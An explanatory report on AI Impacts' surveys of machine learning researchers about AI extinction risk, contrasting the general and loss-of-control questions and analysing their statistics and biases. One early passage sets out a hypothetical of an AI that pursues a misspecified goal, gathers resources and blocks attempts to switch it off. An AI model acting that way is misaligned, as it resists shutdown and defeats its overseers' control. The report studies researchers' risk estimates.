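# Surveys of machine learning researchers on AI extinction risk in general and from loss of control

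## The two questions and why they were asked separately

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a series of surveys that ask machine learning researchers when machines will match people at various tasks and what will follow if they do. In 2022, the survey team added a question that asked a random group of respondents how likely future advances in AI are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 5%. The team asked a second random group the same question but limited the cause to human inability to control advanced AI systems, and the median answer was 10%. Neither median changed in 2023, when the team repeated the survey with several times as many people.

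A catastrophe caused by people's inability to control AI is one kind of AI catastrophe, so it cannot be more likely than all kinds combined. The second median should therefore have been no higher than the first. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, reported the two numbers the day after the survey closed and remarked that their order was weird. It also matters in practice how much of the danger researchers attribute to loss of control and how much to misuse, because research on keeping AI systems under control does little to stop people from using obedient systems to do harm.

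AI Impacts, which runs the ESPAI, describes its work as answering "decision-relevant questions about the future of artificial intelligence" (AI Impacts, 2024). Katja Grace, its co-founder and lead researcher according to TIME's 2024 profile *Katja Grace*, led the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In October 2025, she still listed the 2024 results as forthcoming in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. The respondents are researchers who have recently published in leading AI venues, 738 of them in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023.

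### What could cause the catastrophe

In this report, "the general question" means the broader question and "the control question" means the narrower one. The general question does not specify a cause, and at least four kinds of cause fit it.

Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop advanced AI systems. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) included an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell for why this might happen. Designers may give a system an objective that omits something people care about, and a capable system will often push whatever is omitted to an extreme. It will also act to keep running and gather resources, because both help with the task. For example, a system told to maximise a company's factory output, with no mention of the region's water, might drain the reservoirs and block attempts to switch it off, because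 switching it off would stop production. "Loss of control" is still the usual term for these dangers. For instance, Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reported that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano saw "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control".

In misuse, people deliberately do harm with AI systems that do what they are told. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), the journal article by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues on the 2022 and 2023 surveys, lists eleven worrying scenarios that respondents were shown in 2023. In one, a dangerous group uses AI to help make an engineered virus. The AI in that scenario remains under the group's control.

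An AI accident can happen even when people control the system and nobody intends harm. For example, a nuclear power might use an AI system to read its radar data. If the system mistook a satellite launch for an incoming missile, officers might order a strike on its advice. They could have overruled the system or switched it off at any time, but would not have known that they should.

Harms can also occur with no one at fault, as in another of the eleven scenarios, where near-full automation of labour leaves most people economically powerless. Each employer who replaces staff with AI does something ordinary and legal, but after enough such decisions most people have no labour to withhold and little influence over anything. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and their colleagues call this kind of process gradual disempowerment. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) summarises it as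 several social systems moving, each on its own path, away from human influence and control.

The control question plainly covers the first case, the factory system that resists shutdown, but appears to leave out the engineered virus and the misread radar. The automated economy is harder to classify because a society that cannot reverse its own automation has in some sense lost control of AI, even if every machine in it obeys orders. AI Impacts did not define "inability to control" in the questionnaire, so respondents had to decide for themselves what it included.

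A hypothetical respondent might put the chance of extinction or a similar outcome at 6% through loss of control, 3% through misuse, 1% through an accident and 2% through an automated economy that causes harm with no one at fault, and think that at most one of these will happen. This person should answer 12% to the general question and 6% to the control question, or 8% if they count the automated economy as a failure of control.

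The ESPAI never collected such a breakdown. AI Impacts asked for the probability of extinction or a similar outcome from only one of the four causes, loss of control. Respondents rated how much concern each of the eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, and Grace and colleagues point out that a high rating could mean a scenario seemed especially likely, especially disastrous, or both.

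### How the questions arose

The 2016 survey had one question that touched on extinction. Respondents had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, would exist at some point. They then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median probability for the worst outcome was 5% in both 2016 and 2022.

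The older question gives extinction only as an example of an "extremely bad" outcome, so a respondent could have put a lasting dictatorship or a ruined economy in the same category. Grace wrote that the levels of badness "seemed ambiguous in retrospect", so for 2022 she added two questions that mention extinction explicitly, as a check on the older one. Because the medians on these were 5% and 10%, she thought respondents had probably not been using "extremely bad" for merely disastrous outcomes.

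The check is not exact, because the new questions also dropped the assumption that high-level machine intelligence will exist. For example, a respondent might think that such machines have a 50% chance of ever existing, that there is a 10% chance of extinction if they do, and that weaker AI poses no extinction risk. This respondent should answer 5% to the general question, but 10% to the five-outcome question if extinction is the only extremely bad outcome they have in mind.

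In 2023 AI Impacts added a third version, the 100-year question, which limits the general question to the next century. All three versions begin "What probability do you put on" and describe the outcome as "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differ only in the parts below.

| Question | Added in | Cause | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General question | 2022 | "future AI advances" | none |
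| Control question | 2022 | "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | none |
| 100-year question | 2023 | "future AI advances" | "within the next 100 years" |

In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace explained that she included disempowerment because she is interested in any scenario that is effectively the end of humanity, even if some people might survive it. As a result, the answers don't show how much of the probability respondents assigned was for literal extinction. She suspects that the fraction is low, since some respondents mentioned other outcomes in their written comments. The shared phrase is still more specific than "doom", which *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes can mean extinction, existential catastrophe or permanent disempowerment. Because both questions describe the same outcome, a difference between the answers cannot come from different definitions of the disaster.

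In her first summary, Grace used "x-risk" (existential risk) for the control question and "human extinction" for the general one. A reader commented under the post that the two medians had not seemed surprising at first, because existential risk is broader than human extinction, and that only the exact wordings of the questions had cleared this up.

People outside AI Impacts have since used the general question. The organisers of a public event at Harvard University adapted it for their audience, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

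Pinning down "extremely bad" did not require naming a cause, but Grace and colleagues give other aims for the variations. They wanted to find out how worrying respondents consider each scenario, what respondents think will actually happen, and how far the answers depend on the phrasing. In the preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) had put the first aim more ambitiously, as helping to "isolate exactly how concerning different scenarios are". The later wording is safer because the aims interfere with each other. If two groups answer differently, they may judge the two scenarios differently, or the change in wording may have led them to give different numbers for much the same belief. A single pair of questions cannot show which explanation is right.

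### Separate groups, and two kinds of average

AI Impacts used a split-sample design, in which the survey software randomly assigned each respondent only one of the extinction questions. The published 2022 questionnaire lists both questions together because it is an export from the survey software that doesn't show who received which. In 2023, about half of the respondents got the general question and about a quarter got each of the other two. Everyone also got the older five-outcome question.

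Random assignment should put optimists and pessimists, students and professors, in each group in about the same proportions, so if the answers differ by more than chance would explain, the difference comes from the question. It also prevents people from adjusting a second answer to fit a first. AI Impacts had good reason to worry about wording. Grace reported that in the same 2022 survey, respondents who gave the number of years until a fixed probability of high-level machine intelligence had a combined forecast of 29 years, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years had one of 46 years. The drawback of separate groups is that nobody knows how any one person would have answered both extinction questions.

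The headline figures are medians, and when people answer in round numbers, one changed answer can move the median a lot. If eleven people answer 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 10, 20, 50 and 90%, the median is the sixth answer, 5%. The mean is 17.5%, because a few very high answers pull it up. If one person changes from 5% to 10%, the median doubles to 10%, while the mean rises only to 18%.

Grace first guessed that the gap between the two medians was due to chance. Different people had answered the two questions, and the middle of the answers lay close to the divide between 5% and 10%, so a slightly different sample might have moved a median from one to the other. Means are less prone to such jumps, and the mean was also higher for the control question in 2023, at 19.4% compared with 16.2% for the general question.

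Neither average shows how much people disagree, so survey researchers also report the spread. One measure is the interquartile range, the width of the band that holds the middle half of the answers. In the original list of eleven, that band runs from 1% to 20%, a range of 19 points. Another measure is the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of an answer from the mean, which is about 28 points for the same list. The real answers to the general question also had an interquartile range of 19 points, so "researchers think the risk is 5%" gives the median answer but leaves out how widely they disagree.

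### The conjunction rule

The control question is expected to draw the lower number because it asks about a narrower event, and a narrower event cannot be more probable than the broader one that contains it. For example, if a train is late on 20 mornings out of 100, snow can be the cause on 8 of those mornings or on all 20, but it cannot be the cause on 25, because the train is late every time snow delays it.

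One question was about extinction or severe disempowerment caused by AI advances, and the other was about the same outcome caused by human inability to control AI systems. The second possibility is a special case of the first, so it can't be more probable. AI Impacts described the control question as "necessarily less probable", which is slightly too strong, because someone who thinks loss of control is the only way AI could cause this outcome should give both the same probability.

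The rule applies to one person's beliefs, but it also extends to groups. If everyone answered both questions and nobody's control answer exceeded their own general answer, the median and mean of the control answers could not exceed those of the general answers. This is less certain with separate groups, because chance may have put more pessimists in the group that got the control question. No respondent contradicted themselves, and AI Impacts noted that different people's answers need not be logically consistent with each other. The reversal could also come from the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge the narrower event more probable than the broader one, or from respondents who did not read the control question as the narrower of the two.

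The 100-year question is also narrower than the general one, and its answers followed the rule, with the same median of 5% and a slightly lower mean. Grace relied on the same relationship between narrower and broader questions in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She argued that if some respondents put at least 5% on the outcome within a century, and others put at least 5% on a more specific version of it, then the whole group presumably puts at least 5% on the outcome at any time and from any AI cause. Her conclusion holds for the 5% figure. But the median for the more specific version was 10%, so the same reasoning implies a general risk of at least 10%, twice the median among respondents asked about the general risk directly.

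## How the surveys were run and what respondents answered

### Who received the survey

AI Impacts emailed researchers individually rather than posting an open link, so it knows how many people it asked. For the 2022 survey, it started with everyone who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, in 2021. It divided these researchers at random between its own survey and one by another team, and contacted about 4,271 of those assigned to its own. It received 738 responses, some of them partial, between 12 June and 3 August, a response rate of 17%.

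In 2023 the team invited people who had published in 2022 at any of six venues, which were the two original conferences plus ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. It collected about 21,800 names and found working email addresses for 18,459 of them. Of those people, 2,778 (15%) answered at least one question. Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the two original conferences, 58% of the total, answered much like the full sample, which suggests that adding venues did not change the results much.

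The team also ran a pilot to test whether payment would raise the response rate. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the team offered $50 to 1,003 randomly chosen researchers and nothing to another 1,003. The paid group responded at a much higher rate, so the team offered the reward to everyone, including the unpaid pilot group. The survey took about 16 minutes, and respondents could take the money as a gift card, a prepaid card or a donation to charity. Researchers outside the pilot got an invitation on 15 October and four reminders before the survey closed on 24 October.

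To keep the survey short, the software gave each person a random selection of questions. In 2022 only part of the sample got an extinction question. The general question was answered by 149 people and the control question by 162, together 42% of respondents. In 2023 almost everyone answered an extinction question; 1,321 people answered the general question, 661 the control question and 655 the 100-year question. AI Impacts thinks these group sizes have misled some readers, who may see that only 655 of 2,778 people answered the 100-year question and conclude that the rest refused, when nearly all of them had answered one of the other two versions.

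The one exception to the random selection was in 2022, when people who had taken part in the 2016 survey or a similar one in 2019 got the same questions as before, so that AI Impacts could track changes in their opinions. This should not have affected who got which extinction question, because both questions were new that year.

Question order could also have influenced the answers. The extinction questions came at the end of the 2023 survey, after about half of respondents had rated the eleven worrying scenarios, which may have made them think about disasters. But the software randomly assigned questions separately in each part of the survey, so about the same proportion of each extinction-question group had already seen the scenarios.

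*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought* reports the results of AI Impacts' 2024 survey. The respondents had again published at top AI venues. AI Impacts describes it as the largest survey of AI researchers up to that time, but its 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents. The answers below are from 2022 and 2023.

### Answers to the extinction questions

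Grace and colleagues give the following results. The last column, the share of people who answered 10% or more, covers 2023 only.

| Question | Year | N | Mean | Standard deviation | Median | Interquartile range | Answered 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 2022 | 149 | 15.7% | 22.1 | 5% | 19 | – |
| General | 2023 | 1,321 | 16.2% | 23 | 5% | 19 | 47% |
| Control | 2022 | 162 | 20.5% | 26.2 | 10% | 29 | – |
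| Control | 2023 | 661 | 19.4% | 26 | 10% | 29 | 51% |
| 100-year | 2023 | 655 | 14.4% | 22.2 | 5% | 19.9 | 41% |

The medians and interquartile ranges of the general and control questions were the same in both years. The control question's mean was 4.8 percentage points above the general question's in 2022 and 3.2 points above it in 2023. The 2023 groups were larger, so chance had less effect on their means.

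In every row, the standard deviation is larger than the mean. Nobody can answer below 0%, so this happens when most answers are low and a minority are very high. Answers also varied more among people who got the control question, with the middle half covering 29 percentage points, compared with 19 for the general question.

The last column shows the share of respondents who answered 10% or higher. In the text, Grace and colleagues write that between 41% and 51% of respondents estimated a "greater than 10% chance" of extinction or severe disempowerment, but they label the figure that shows the same shares "10% or higher". The label must be right, because the median of the 661 answers to the control question was 10%. The median is the 331st answer in order of size, so at most 330 people, or 49.9%, can have answered more than 10%. The preprint gives the share as 51.4%, or about 340 people, so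 it must include those who answered exactly 10%.

The doubled median also looks less dramatic given these shares. The share of respondents who answered 10% or more was only about four points higher for the control question, at 51% compared with 47%, but that difference took the share past one half and so doubled the median.

### Answers to the five-outcome question

AI Impacts also repeated the five-outcome question from 2016 in both surveys. It received 559 answers in 2022 and 2,704 in 2023, when respondents had to answer it to continue the survey.

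| Outcome | Mean 2016 | Mean 2022 | Mean 2023 | Median 2022 | Median 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing) | 27% | 24% | 23% | 10% | 10% |
| On balance good | 30% | 26% | 29% | 20% | 25% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 18% | 21% | 15% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 14% | 17% | 18% | 10% | 15% |
| Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction) | 9% | 14% | 9% | 5% | 5% |

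The median probability respondents gave to an extremely good outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022. The median for an extremely bad outcome was 5% in all three surveys, but the mean rose from 9% to 14% and then fell back to 9%. The share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023.

In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. In 2022, a quarter of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 0%.

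The 2023 answers to the five-outcome question are hard to reconcile with the answers to the general question. On the five-outcome question, respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a mean probability of 9%, but on the general question a random half of them gave extinction or severe disempowerment a mean of 16.2%. One would expect the first figure to be higher, because the five-outcome question covers more kinds of disaster and assumes that very capable machines will exist.

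Some respondents may have imagined machines that permanently take power from humanity but treat people well, and may not have counted that as extremely bad. The format may also matter, because the five probabilities had to add up to 100%, so raising one meant lowering another. The mean answers to the two questions differed by about seven percentage points among largely the same researchers, more than twice the 3.2-point gap between the general and control questions.

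In 2022, the means for the two questions were close, at 14% and 15.7%. By 2023, only the five-outcome mean had fallen. If researchers had simply become less worried, both means should have fallen.

### Whether worried researchers answered more often

In early January 2024, news stories about the 2023 results reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* opened with these stories. A survey can exaggerate how worried a profession is if worried people are more willing to take part, which is a form of non-response bias. About 85% of the researchers AI Impacts reached in 2023 did not answer, so such a bias could in principle be large.

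A response rate of 15% is fairly normal for a survey of this size. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26%, but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was about 10%. A later survey of AI researchers, which used similar recruitment methods and had a similar number of respondents, had a response rate of 4%. Answers to a survey with a normal response rate can still be unrepresentative.

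AI Impacts replies in its FAQ that most recipients could not have known the survey would ask about extinction. The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. It included links to earlier surveys and some of the team's names and affiliations, so a recipient who already knew AI Impacts might have guessed. In 2022, Grace tried invitations with different logos, including those of AI Impacts and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that works on AI safety. Before reminders, 8% or 9% of recipients responded to each combination. She cautions that this was not a careful experiment, since she was changing other parts of the invitation at the same time.

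People could still leave after seeing the questions. In 2023, 3,270 people opened the survey, and 492 of them left without answering anything. They could see at most three pages before having to answer a question, and only the third page mentioned extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. On average, 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it.

For the 2023 extinction questions, AI Impacts considered a worst case in which the 5% of respondents who left early were the least worried, and another 5%, the least worried of those remaining, skipped the question. The true median would then be at about the 45th percentile of the answers received, which is still a probability of 5%.

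The same reasoning is less reassuring for the 2022 survey, which only 536 of the 738 respondents (73%) finished. If the missing 27% had all been the least worried, the true median would be near the 32nd percentile of the answers received, which for the general question might be as low as 1% or 2%. That is an extreme case, since people also abandon surveys because they are busy or bored.

Nearly everyone who started the 2023 survey finished it. If mostly unworried people had dropped out in 2022, the extinction medians should therefore have fallen in 2023, but they did not. The mean probability of an extremely bad outcome on the five-outcome question did fall, from 14% to 9%, so dropouts may have inflated some of the 2022 figures.

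Grace and colleagues also used public information to compare 369 people who answered the 2023 survey with 589 who did not. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as invitees in general, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

These imbalances probably did not raise the extinction figures much. The median was 5% in both industry and academia. Women generally expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but made up only about a tenth of the researchers. Respondents who had studied in Asia gave a median of 10%, compared with 5% for those who had studied in North America or Europe, so a sample with more Asian-educated researchers would have been slightly more pessimistic. The comparison cannot reveal every bias, because two researchers of the same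 age, sex, country and employer may differ in how much they worry about AI, and only the more worried one may have answered.

AI Impacts looked separately at respondents who were unlikely to have taken the survey out of concern about AI. The survey asked how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% chose "a great deal", the option for people with a particular interest in the subject. Those who chose "a little" or "very little" gave a median probability of 5% to human extinction or severe disempowerment, the same as the median for all respondents. Those who chose "a lot" or "a great deal" gave a median of 9%.

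This is good evidence that the 5% figure is not due to enthusiasts. It is weaker evidence about the control question, because AI Impacts combined all three versions of the question in this check. The 10% median for the control question could be lower among people who had thought little about the subject.

One table in the paper, which shows a much larger effect of interest, is probably wrong. In it, 71% of those who had thought a lot about the subject gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. But the next table gives a median of 5% for the same outcome among people who had thought more. If both tables group people in the same way, they cannot both be right, because a group in which 71% answered above 10% would have a median above 10%.

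Some researchers also decline to take part because they object to the effects they expect such surveys to have. In 2024, AI Impacts gave people who declined a link to explain why. Twelve did, and two of them said they wanted to prevent consequences such as campaigns to slow AI down or attention to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems". Twelve explanations from tens of thousands of invitees are too few to show how common this motive is, but if people who share it are less worried about extinction than their colleagues, their absence raises the survey's figures.

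Critics have also pointed to the research's funding, which came from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Both also support work to reduce risks from AI. The FTX Future Fund had encouraged the 2022 survey and had planned to fund it but did not, because the cryptocurrency company FTX went bankrupt.

In an FAQ for AI Impacts, Grace writes that money for such surveys is easy to find, so there is little reason to please any one funder, and that much of it is paid to respondents to reduce bias. Outsiders cannot check her account of her own incentives, but they can check the work, because the team registered the 2023 survey and its planned analysis and published the questions and anonymised answers.

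### Why the groups are still comparable

Even a large non-response bias would not by itself explain why respondents gave higher answers to the control question. Suppose that half of all researchers are worried and would answer 20% to either question, while the other half would answer 2%. The mean across all researchers would be 11% on both questions. If worried researchers are twice as likely to take the survey, they make up two thirds of respondents, and the mean rises to 14% on both questions.

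That is three points too high, but the error is the same for both questions because random assignment makes worried people about two thirds of each group. If the wording makes no difference, the two means should still be about the same.

Random assignment cannot show how people who did not respond would have reacted to the two wordings. In the same example, if the question about loss of control led worried researchers to answer 26% instead of 20%, while the others still answered 2%, the mean would rise from 11% to 14% across the whole profession and from 14% to 18% among respondents. The survey would correctly show that the wording matters, but it would overstate the effect as four percentage points instead of three.

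The comparison would also fail if one wording made more people skip the question or leave the survey. There is no sign of this in 2023, when the three groups that answered were almost exactly a half, a quarter and a quarter, as AI Impacts had intended.

### How the level compares with other surveys

Other surveys, several of which Grace and colleagues list, have produced lower figures, but none asked quite the same question. In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML. The respondents' median probability for an extremely bad outcome was 2%, compared with 5% in the 2016 and 2022 ESPAI. The 2019 survey used the same five outcomes as ESPAI but defined high-level machine intelligence differently. AI Impacts warns that because of such changes, much of the 2019 data is not directly comparable with its own.

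In 2022, Ezra Karger and colleagues ran a forecasting tournament in which they asked participants how likely AI is to cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 3% among AI experts, 2% among experts on nuclear and biological risks, 4.75% among people who study existential risk in general, and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events.

The closest ESPAI equivalent is the 100-year question, which had a median answer of 5%. That question covers about 23 more years and includes severe disempowerment as well as extinction, so its answers should be somewhat higher even if both groups hold the same beliefs. The tournament's figure for AI experts is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval, which allows for the small number of experts, of 0.49% to 10%. That range includes the ESPAI's 5%. The interval for superforecasters is 0.10% to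 0.75%, and the differences in wording would need to have a very large effect to explain the gap between that range and 5% on their own.

A 2022 survey asked 327 computational linguists whether AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, and 36% agreed. This result is hard to compare with median probabilities from other surveys because respondents were not asked for a probability, and someone who puts the chance at 5% might or might not call that plausible.

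Grace and colleagues do not claim that their respondents are good at forecasting. The respondents are experts in building and studying AI systems, and their answers to many questions differ so much that only a limited number can be close to the truth.

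## Whether the gap exceeds chance and what can be calculated from it

### How a small difference doubled the median

Grace first attributed the higher median on the loss-of-control question to chance, because the middle of the answers lay near the divide between 5% and 10%. Zvi Mowshowitz explained this divide in *AI Impacts Survey*, a blog post about the 2023 results. Almost nobody gives an answer such as 7%, so the median stays at 5% when slightly fewer than half of respondents answer 10% or more, and jumps to 10% when more than half do.

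Suppose that 51 of 100 respondents answer 5% or less, several of them exactly 5%, and the other 49 answer 10% or more. The median is halfway between the 50th and 51st answers in order of size. Both are 5%, so the median is 5%. If two people change their answers from 5% to 10%, the 50th and 51st answers both become 10%. The median doubles, although the other 98 answers are unchanged and the mean rises by only a tenth of a percentage point.

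The real groups differed by a little more than this. In 2023, the share answering 10% or more was four percentage points higher for the control question than for the general question, and the median was twice as high. The share was six points lower for the 100-year question than for the general question, but both medians were 5%.

The calculations below are new, and neither AI Impacts nor Mowshowitz published them. They use only the group sizes, means, standard deviations and shares that Grace and colleagues reported.

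Chance could easily have doubled the median in a single survey. In the two 2023 groups combined, 48% of respondents answered 10% or more. Suppose the same share of all researchers would do so whichever question they were asked. Groups of the 2023 sizes would then have a general median of 5% and a control median of 10% a little less than one time in five. If the share was the same in 2022, that year's smaller groups would have those medians about as often. But both surveys would have them only about 4% of the time. Grace's explanation was reasonable in August 2022, when there was only one survey, but became less convincing when the second produced the same medians.

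Mowshowitz thought that both 5% and 10% were misleading and that the "real" median was more like 8%. To check this, suppose that people round their answers, so those who answer 5% believe something between 2.5% and 7.5%, and those who answer 10% believe something between 7.5% and 12.5%. Suppose also that, on each question, about 15% of respondents answer 5% and about 15% answer 10%. The unrounded medians would then be about 6.5% for the general question and 7.8% for the control question. These figures depend on the assumptions, and some people who answer 10% may mean only that the risk is not negligible. But under any similar assumptions, the general median would be below 7.5%, the control median would be above it, and the two would be much closer together than 5% and 10%.

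Rounding explains why the median doubled, but not why the mean was higher. If the only difference were that four more people in every hundred answered 10% instead of 5% on the loss-of-control question, its mean would be 0.2 percentage points higher. In 2023 it was 3.2 points higher, so the groups must also have differed among the larger answers.

### Testing the means

A mean from a random sample will differ somewhat from the mean that the whole population would have given. The standard error measures the typical size of that difference, and equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of answers. For 2023, the calculation has four steps:

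1. The general question had 1,321 answers with a standard deviation of 23 points, so the standard error of its mean is 23 / √1,321, or about 0.63 points.
2. The control question had 661 answers with a standard deviation of 26 points, so the standard error of its mean is 26 / √661, or about 1.01 points.
3. The standard error of the difference between the means is √(0.63² + 1.01²), or about 1.2 points.
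4. The difference was 19.4 − 16.2 = 3.2 points, which is about 2.7 standard errors.

The last figure is called z. If the wording had no effect, chance would produce a z of at least 2.7 in either direction about seven times in a thousand. Researchers in many fields call a result statistically significant if chance would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time, which corresponds to a z above about 2.

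The table gives the same calculation for 2022 and for both years combined, and a similar one for the share of people who answered 10% or more. Each difference is the loss-of-control figure minus the general figure.

| Comparison | Difference (points) | Standard error | z | How often chance alone would produce a gap this large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Means, 2022 | 4.8 | 2.7 | 1.75 | 8% |
| Means, 2023 | 3.2 | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.7% |
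| Means, both years | 3.5 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 0.2% |
| Share answering 10% or more, 2023 | 4 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 9% |

The 2022 gap was larger than the 2023 gap, but the groups were so small that it could plausibly have been chance. The 2023 gap is harder to attribute to chance, and the 2023 survey was also a fairer test. Grace noticed the 2022 gap only after seeing the answers, and anyone who looks through enough results will find some patterns that are due to chance. By 2023 there was a specific pattern to look for, and it appeared again.

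The row for both years gives more weight to 2023 because its estimate is more precise. It treats the two surveys as independent, which is not quite right if some researchers answered an extinction question in both years.

The difference in shares is less clear. Its z is 1.7 using the rounded figures of 47% and 51%, or about 1.85 using the preprint's more exact 51.4% for the control question. Both are below 2. This does not conflict with the result for the means, because a share counts all answers of at least 10% equally, whether they are 20% or 80%.

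Even if the wording had an effect, its size is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in the 2023 means runs from 0.9 to 5.5 points. The observed difference of 3.2 points is about 0.13 of a standard deviation, below the 0.2 that psychologists conventionally call a small effect. The doubled median therefore exaggerates a modest difference, but chance alone is a poor explanation for it.

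These tests also understate how surprising the gap is, because they measure it from zero. The two means should be equal only if researchers think loss of control is the only way AI could cause the catastrophe. If they instead attribute four fifths of the risk to loss of control, the mean for the control question should have been about 13%, four fifths of 16.2%. The actual mean of 19.4% is more than six points higher, a difference of over five standard errors. The more risk researchers attribute to misuse, accidents and other causes, the harder it is to explain the control answers by chance.

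### What the authors tested and what a rank test would add

Grace and colleagues did not report a test of the two extinction wordings, but they did test a wording change in a question about how much society should prioritise AI safety research. Half of the 2023 respondents who got that question saw an extra example of such research, on reducing bias in AI systems. The team compared the two versions with Welch's t-test, which uses essentially the same calculation as the one above, and found no significant difference (p = 0.564, an effect of 0.03 standard deviations).

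The paper also has a long table of tests comparing the 2022 and 2023 forecasts of when AI will reach various milestones. The team used Yuen's test, which leaves out the most extreme answers at both ends before comparing means.

For the extinction questions, the paper gives only a chart of the means and medians, with bars that extend one standard error each way. Even when these bars do not overlap, the difference may be due to chance. In 2022, they ran from about 13.9% to 17.5% for the general question and from 18.4% to 22.6% for the control question, but chance would produce a gap of that size 8% of the time. Grace and colleagues call the answers to the three extinction questions "mostly consistent", which fairly describes their size but does not address whether the wording had an effect.

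The anonymised answers are public, so anyone can run further tests. Kauk (2026) reused the 2023 data in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* to compare researchers' answers with those of AI systems. He found that the middle 90% of researchers' answers to the general question ran from 0% to 70%. So about one respondent in twenty, or roughly 66 people, must have answered 70% or more, and their answers account for at least 3.5 points of the 16.2% mean.

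With groups this large, such lopsided answers have little effect on the reliability of the test of the means. But they make the result harder to interpret, because a few people can have a large effect on a mean. If the control wording led four people in every hundred to answer 85% instead of 5%, and everyone else's answer stayed the same, the mean would rise by 3.2 points and the share answering 10% or more would rise by four points, matching both of the 2023 differences. The mean would also rise by 3.2 points if the wording led 32 people in every hundred to answer ten points higher.

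The interquartile range was ten points wider for the question about loss of control than for the general question. Answers near the very top don't directly affect that range, so the difference suggests that more than a few extreme answers changed. The published summaries don't settle this, though.

A rank test would help because it uses only the order of the answers. The most common version, the Mann–Whitney test, pairs every answer to the control question with every answer to the general question, which makes 873,181 pairs for 2023. It then calculates the share of pairs in which the control answer is higher, counting ties as half. If the wording made no difference, this share should be close to 50%. With groups of these sizes, chance would not usually produce a share above about 53%.

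A rank test counts only which of two answers is higher, so 85% and 25% count the same against 20%, and a few very high answers have little influence on the result. If four people in a hundred had moved from 5% to 85%, the share of pairs would be only about 52%, and the test would probably not detect the change. A moderate rise among a third of respondents could push the share well past 53%. A clear result would therefore suggest that the wording affects many researchers, while a weak one would suggest that the higher mean depends mostly on a few very worried people.

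Counting how many people in each group gave each answer would also show how common answers such as 7% are, and whether the control group gave more answers of 50% or above. AI Impacts has published the 2022 answers too, so the same checks are possible for both years.

### Why the risk from other causes cannot be found by subtraction

The answers to the two questions cannot be used to divide up the risk. The probability of an AI catastrophe from any cause, minus the probability of one from loss of control, should equal the probability of one without loss of control, such as one from misuse. But the result is negative, which a probability cannot be: 16.2 − 19.4 = −3.2 points with the 2023 means, and 5 − 10 = −5 points with the medians. Dividing the second probability by the first fails too, because loss of control would account for 120% of the risk by the means and 200% by the medians.

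Sampling error does not easily explain why subtracting the means gives a negative risk from other causes. The 95% confidence interval for the 2023 difference runs from −5.5 to −0.9 points, entirely below zero. The 2022 interval, from −10.2 to 0.6 points, includes small positive values, but only because that survey was less precise.

Subtracting medians can also mislead when everyone's answers are perfectly consistent. Suppose three people answer both questions as follows.

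| Person | Any AI cause | Loss of control | Other causes | Loss of control as a share of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 1% | 1% | 50% |
| B | 10% | 2% | 8% | 20% |
| C | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Median | 10% | 2% | 1% | 50% |

Nobody in this example breaks the conjunction rule. Subtracting the medians gives 10 − 2 = 8 points for other causes, but the median of the three people's own figures for other causes is 1 point. B gave the median answer to both questions, so the subtraction gives B's figure, while the median figure is A's. In a split-sample survey, nobody can detect this error, because each person answers only one of the two questions.

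Means do not have this problem. In the example, the means are about 20.7% for any cause and 17.7% for loss of control, and the 3-point difference is exactly the mean of the three people's figures for other causes. So if respondents answered consistently and the random groups were large, subtracting the means would give a sound estimate of the average risk from other causes.

It would still not give the share of the risk that a typical researcher attributes to loss of control. In the example, dividing the means gives 85%, because C's high answers dominate both totals, and dividing the medians gives 20%, but the median of the three people's individual shares is 50%. That median can be calculated only if the same people give both probabilities.

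Causes can also overlap, which affects what subtraction would measure. If terrorists released an AI system that they then could not stop, the catastrophe would involve both misuse and loss of control. Subtracting the risk from loss of control would exclude this catastrophe, so the remainder would understate the risk from misuse.

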